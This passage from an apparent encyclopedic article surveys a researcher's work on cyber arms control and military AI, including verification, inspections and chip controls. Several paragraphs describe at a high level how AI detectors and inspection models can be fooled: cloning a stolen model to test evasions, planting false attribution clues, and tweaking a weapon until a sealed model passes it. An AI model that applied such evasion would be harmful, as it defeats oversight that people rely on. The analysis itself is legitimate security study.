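Proxies are a more serious difficulty. An intelligence service can work from a rented server or an ordinary office outside the monitored networks, or leave an attack to supposedly independent "patriotic hackers". It can also omit a gateway from the system. The paper acknowledges that no technical measure can fully prevent such evasion as long as a state controls its own records.

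They replied that a state that cheats risks being caught. A victim can compare the accused state's records with its own, and a connection that appears in only one set would expose the deception. Major operations take years and may leave traces in a monitored network even if the attack itself comes from elsewhere. If investigators later prove that a state lied, nobody will believe its records in the next crisis.

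These arguments work better against a careless attacker than a careful one. A state that was not involved will have clean records, but so will a guilty state that kept the whole operation outside its monitored networks. The records can therefore support only the claim that the attack did not come from the monitored networks. This could still be useful when the accused state has a reputation for honesty and the victim wants a reason not to retaliate. It would be least useful for the states that others suspect most often. Reinhold and Reuter wrote that the calming effect depends directly on a state's credibility.

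### What the experts thought

For the 2023 study of obstacles to cyber arms control, Pleil interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland in December 2021 and January 2022. They included arms control and cybersecurity researchers and people involved in policy. Pleil, Reinhold and Reuter then compared the answers with the literature.

The obstacles the experts named most often were states' lack of interest in an agreement and the lack of definitions. One expert said that governments were still finding out what cyber tools could do for them and feared that rivals would cheat. Another denied that cyberweapons exist, arguing that a program is "just a script". The experts also cited dual use, rapid technical change and the role of private companies, which own most of the infrastructure. They considered verification difficult too, because inspectors might have to look so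 deeply into a state's systems that they would learn how to attack them.

The experts considered political will more important than the literature had. In 2010, the security researcher Kenneth Geers thought the danger of cyberattacks might be enough to bring states together. The authors took this contrast as a sign that international cooperation had since become harder.

The ten experts interviewed are too few to represent the whole field, and all of them came from the Global North. Most had a background in political science, and Reinhold suggested in the dissertation that gaps in technical knowledge may have led some experts to misjudge whether cyber arms control could work. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

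The three authors concluded that states should prohibit and punish certain uses of cyber tools rather than try to control the tools. One interviewee pointed to the treaty on chemical weapons, which defines them partly by their purpose because many dangerous chemicals also have peaceful uses. The comparison is imperfect, since that treaty bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. According to the study's appendix, another expert proposed that the states with such capabilities agree on which targets are acceptable.

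A ban on certain uses would work only if states could find out who had broken it. The authors thought this had become more realistic because investigators were regularly attributing attacks, which many people had considered impossible ten years earlier. The logging system could help by ruling out some suspects.

The assessment model would matter less under such a ban. If attacking a hospital is illegal, a court or a UN body does not need to decide whether the software was a weapon, and an indiscriminate program like NotPetya would no longer fall outside the rules. The model would remain useful for export control, where officials must decide before anyone has used the product.

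ExTRUST, by contrast, addresses the possession of vulnerabilities. Under a ban on use, states could still hoard them and thieves could still steal them, as happened with EternalBlue. The system also avoids one of the experts' main objections, because no inspector has to look inside a stockpile. But a government would have no reason to take part unless it was already willing to give up some of its secrets.

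## Arms control for military AI

Reinhold began working on military AI while he was still writing his dissertation on cyberweapons. The two fields are technically close, and Reinhold and Reuter (2022) called the technologies "natural siblings" in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. Like cyberweapons, AI is software, and writing it takes much the same programming skills. Armed forces can also build it into almost any process that requires a decision.

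Developers often assemble attack software from interchangeable modules, as they did with the spying program Flame, so they can add an AI component as another module. Training AI is also easier for software than for physical systems. A developer can build an artificial computer network to exact specifications and train the program there, whereas a self-driving vehicle eventually needs training in the physical world.

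AI systems resemble cyberweapons in ways that mostly make arms control harder. They are just as easy to copy and as hard to count, and their civilian and military versions may look the same.

### The 2022 book

The chapter with Reuter appeared in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection that Reinhold edited with Schörnig, who leads PRIF's research group on emerging technology. Its subtitle calls machine learning "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning makes weapons faster and harder to control, but it can also help inspectors check whether states are keeping their agreements.

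Among the contributors, Anja Dahlmann wrote about autonomous weapons and Kolja Brockmann about the spread of military AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool*, by Schörnig (2022), discusses how AI could help arms control. Reinhold's chapter, "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", is about limiting AI, and his chapter with Reuter covers both topics for cyberweapons.

### AI in cyberweapons

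Every newly connected device gives attackers another possible way in and defenders more data to search, while defenders have to react almost instantly. Reinhold and Reuter therefore expected armed forces to leave more of this defence to software, until automatic systems block attacks without human intervention.

Automatic defence is older than modern AI, but with machine learning, people may be unable to reconstruct how the software reached a decision. Researchers on explainable AI are trying to solve this, either by showing the reasoning as it happens or by recovering it afterwards. Reinhold and Reuter doubted that real-time explanations would help in a cyberattack, because an operator with seconds to respond has no time to study them. The operator will probably trust the machine, often without knowing what data its developers trained it on.

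This could be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a program detects an intrusion and disables a server abroad. The other government will want to know why, and the government that owns the program may be unable to explain. Without that explanation, the two countries lose one of the simplest ways to calm a conflict.

AI could also make attribution less reliable. A program may name the wrong attacker because it was poorly trained or because somebody planted false clues. Reinhold and Reuter also described how an attacker who steals the defender's model and its training data can build a copy, test attacks on it privately and choose one that the original will overlook or blame on someone else.

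They expected commercial security products to push armed forces in the same direction, since commanders would not want to fall behind. That expectation has held up well. In *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (March 2026), Reinhold described companies as the main source of new military AI, with armed forces adapting finished products instead of developing their own. However, his evidence comes mostly from drones and battlefield software, and little of it concerns hacking.

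The chapter is weaker on how AI helps attackers. It mainly covers software that sorts data and chooses responses, and leaves out AI that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, which AI systems can now do. The textbook edition, Reinhold and Reuter (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, has few changes.

The omission matters for Reinhold's other proposals. His assessment model treats rare exploits and long preparation as signs of a cyberweapon, but both are weaker signs if AI can do the work quickly. ExTRUST might work better, because two states that search the same software with similar AI models are more likely to find the same flaws. But manufacturers can also run this search, so some stockpiles could lose their value without any agreement between states.

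### AI as an inspector's tool

Reinhold and Reuter also suggested several ways AI could help arms control. It could look for anomalies in the information that states give each other to build confidence, or for military sites in satellite images. It could also track the spread of cyberweapons. Attackers nearly always change code before reusing it, so a search for exact copies fails, but a trained program can estimate how closely two pieces of code are related.

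A similar method could help attribute cyberattacks. Military hacking units reuse their tools and develop habits, such as a particular way of structuring code. Investigators already compare these traces with earlier attacks, and AI may detect similarities that the attackers are unaware of.

The most original suggestion is to use AI's opacity to protect states' secrets during weapons inspections. An AI program could examine an item and reveal only whether it is a weapon. To detect tampering, the parties would give the program a digital seal, a long number calculated from its file. If anyone changed the file, recalculating the number would give a different result.

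The seal shows that nobody has altered the program since the parties approved it, but the program may have been wrong from the start. The chapter's warning about stolen models also applies here. A state is unlikely to trust an inspection program it could not examine, but if it has a copy, it can keep modifying a weapon until the program passes it. Reinhold and Reuter called their ideas mere outlines and expected further difficulties in practice.

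### Where limits could apply

In the same chapter, Reinhold reported the main case against verifiable arms control for AI. Agreements need something to measure, he and Reuter wrote, citing Burgers and Robinson, who had dismissed cyber arms control as unviable. A trained AI system is structured data. Inspectors cannot usefully count it or tell from the data how capable the system is or whether its purpose is civilian or military, so they have only the owner's declaration to rely on.

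Reinhold and Reuter accepted that this was a major obstacle. Because a system's performance depends largely on its training, they asked whether states could control the trade in training data instead, and referred readers to Reinhold's chapter for a fuller evaluation. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an article with the same title as Reinhold's chapter, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also examined what makes AI hard to control and proposed steps that could already improve the chances of later agreements.

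In *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a paper for the European Union (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), Reinhold divided the training of current AI systems into five steps: collecting data, curating it, processing it into a model, testing the model and optimising it. He wrote this as a technical introduction and did not attach controls to the steps, but they help show where controls might fit. Suppose a state is training a program to recognise tanks in drone pictures.

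To train an AI system to recognise tanks, a state must collect thousands of pictures of them. Export controls could cover such collections, and a seller would struggle to present a large set of labelled infrared images of military vehicles as a civilian product. But data is easy to copy, and an army at war takes new pictures every day and can generate artificial ones.

Developers then curate the data by balancing it. If most of the tanks are pictured in snow, the program may learn to recognise snow rather than tanks. An agreement could require records of the data, for example to show that it includes enough tractors and ambulances. But a rival with access to these records would learn what the program recognises badly and how to fool it.

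**Processing** takes chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. Such measurements are best suited to very large models, because a state could train a simple tank recogniser on ordinary equipment. Even in a large data centre, inspectors cannot tell from the power supply what the computers are working on.

States could agree on a minimum standard and test the program on pictures it has never processed. A good result may not hold when there is smoke, camouflage or bad weather, and the state could install a different version after the test.

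During optimising, people check the program's answers and adjust the program. Reinhold pointed to a growing market in which suppliers sell or rent general models and customers finish the training with their own, perhaps secret, data. The supplier's product may therefore be entirely civilian until the customer trains it on military data, such as data on tanks. Authorities could require suppliers to know their customers, but they would still not see what happens on a military base.

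The owner usually leaves the model unchanged once the program is in service, so an inspector with access to the drone could use a digital seal to check that it carries the version that passed the test. Seals do not work for systems that keep learning during use, because their models keep changing. Hoffberger-Pippan, who wrote the legal part of the EU paper, thought there was a case for prohibiting such learning in weapons that find and attack targets without further human input, because they might behave unpredictably. A prohibition would also make seals more useful.

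A test followed by a seal is probably the most practical of these options, but it would still require states to let inspectors near their weapons.

### Advice for the European Union

The EU paper is based on briefs for four seminars on AI and arms control. Reinhold, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan of PRIF and Alexander Blanchard wrote the section on the military use of AI, particularly with conventional weapons. Other specialists covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

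In the technical part, Reinhold wrote that armed forces mainly want AI for faster decisions and autonomy. An American research project called Convergence aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and Israel has used a program called The Gospel in Gaza to analyse surveillance data and preselect targets. Autonomy lets a drone travel further or keep working after it loses its radio connection. Reinhold was concerned that demand for cheap drones that navigate and recognise images by themselves could bring AI into military systems without regulation.

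Hoffberger-Pippan dealt with the law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review new weapons for legality. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, including its software, almost certainly needs such a review. Lawyers disagree about programs that only advise a commander. Some think a review is necessary if the advice is an integral part of military decisions, while others think it depends on whether the state has chosen to extend its reviews that far. This leaves a large gap in the reviews, because a commander with 20 seconds to decide may do little more than confirm the program's advice.

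The paper also covers a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and 52 states had endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, but Hoffberger-Pippan thought it could contribute to customary law if states also came to regard its rules as obligatory. It calls for technical safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Hoffberger-Pippan considered these more tangible than "meaningful human control", which diplomats had mostly talked about before. The EU's AI Act does not apply to purely military goods, but according to the paper's legal part, there is no convincing reason to exclude dual-use technology from it.

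In the ethical part, Blanchard examined the role of ethics in international debates and how armed forces apply ethical principles. UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty of humanitarian law, which has left ethical arguments less developed than legal ones. One lasting objection is that such weapons violate human dignity. Its supporters argue that a machine cannot understand the gravity of killing, and that it reduces people to data points by comparing them with a general target profile. Both arguments would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, and to soldiers as well as civilians. Sceptics reply that other weapons may not respect dignity any more than autonomous ones do, and Blanchard wanted more research on this.

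Blanchard also criticised how armed forces put ethical principles into practice. American and Australian defence organisations have published flowcharts of questions for staff who develop or use AI. Critics say these leave difficult moral judgements to a buyer or programmer who may lack the expertise to make them.

Besides the possible prohibition on continued learning, the legal part mentions regular reviews of systems that learn after deployment. Blanchard suggested reviving a 2013 proposal for an international panel of ethics and philosophy experts, and called for institutions with clear responsibilities and shared standards. The three authors made no joint recommendations, and Reinhold's part is descriptive, so none of these proposals can be credited to him alone.

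### The CNTR Monitor and the chip supply

Reinhold's work for the research cluster in Frankfurt moved from AI software towards the hardware it runs on. He wrote a chapter on AI, semiconductors and the military for CNTR Monitor's *Perspectives on Dual Use* (2024). He also worked with Abdullah Kasim Korkusuz, Schörnig and Liska Suckau to compare the national security strategies of twelve countries.

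Apart from shorter pieces on other technologies, the 2025 issue was about AI and global security. According to PEASEC, it covered military planning and state strategy, the risks of AI in biotechnology and chemistry, and the use of AI for verification. Neither PRIF's press release nor PEASEC's announcement specifies which part Reinhold wrote. PEASEC credits Reuter and Stefka Schmid with the part on the race for innovation.

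His views are easier to identify in the March 2026 article because he wrote it alone. It appeared in a journal of technology assessment, the study of how new technologies are likely to affect society. The author's note still lists him at PRIF, in both the cluster and the international security department. Reinhold argued that assessors are too slow because they expect to study a technology before armed forces use it. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with AI and improved them during the fighting, in cycles that he said took weeks.

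He recommended that assessors examine source code, hardware limits and data, involve engineers, and consider defence policy. This would help with commercial products whose makers are willing to cooperate. It is less clear who would give assessors the source code of a weapon in use, and the article does not address this. Reinhold acknowledged that he had no complete method and that his advice was not based on an empirical study.

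Reinhold's interest in chips is more promising for arms control. He suggested semiconductors as a main focus for assessors because chips have measurable properties and companies compete publicly over them. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest structures, and it depends on optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Factories in Taiwan produce most of these chips.

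Advanced chips are close to the countable physical object that Reinhold and Reuter could not find in AI software in 2022. But Reinhold proposed chips as a subject for assessment and did not design a treaty around them. The restrictions he described are American export controls. They are not arms control in the usual sense, because China has not agreed to them and has responded by spending billions on its own industry. Limits on advanced chips would also do little about commercial drones with publicly available AI software, the kind of weapon he discussed most.

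The article has some minor technical errors, such as attributing Google's video model Veo 3 to OpenAI, but they do not affect his argument about chips.

### Risks he writes about and risks he leaves aside

Reinhold writes mostly about what happens when states use AI too quickly or understand it too little. His subjects include opaque decisions, false attribution, autonomous weapons, the spread of military AI and, more recently, countries' dependence on a few chip suppliers. He has left chemical and biological risks largely to colleagues and has mentioned AI in nuclear forces only briefly.

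Reinhold does not discuss loss of control over advanced AI in the chapter with Reuter, his part of the EU paper or the 2026 article. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. He comes closest when he mentions artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. In January 2025 he called it "still only a vision" but said it might develop strategies based on goals. In March 2026 he wrote that leaders of AI companies were openly discussing how to reach it and that its feasibility was controversial. He did not ask either time what would happen if its goals conflicted with those of its owners.

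The CNTR Monitor focused on technologies that were already in use or about to be, rather than on the bleak scenarios of fully automated war that often dominate discussions of AI, according to co-editor Malte Göttsche in PRIF's 2025 press release. The Monitor's focus was an editorial decision and does not show what Reinhold thinks about longer-term dangers. His concern about operators who cannot understand or stop a fast system overlaps with those dangers, but he attributes the problem to time pressure, poor training data and too much trust in machines.
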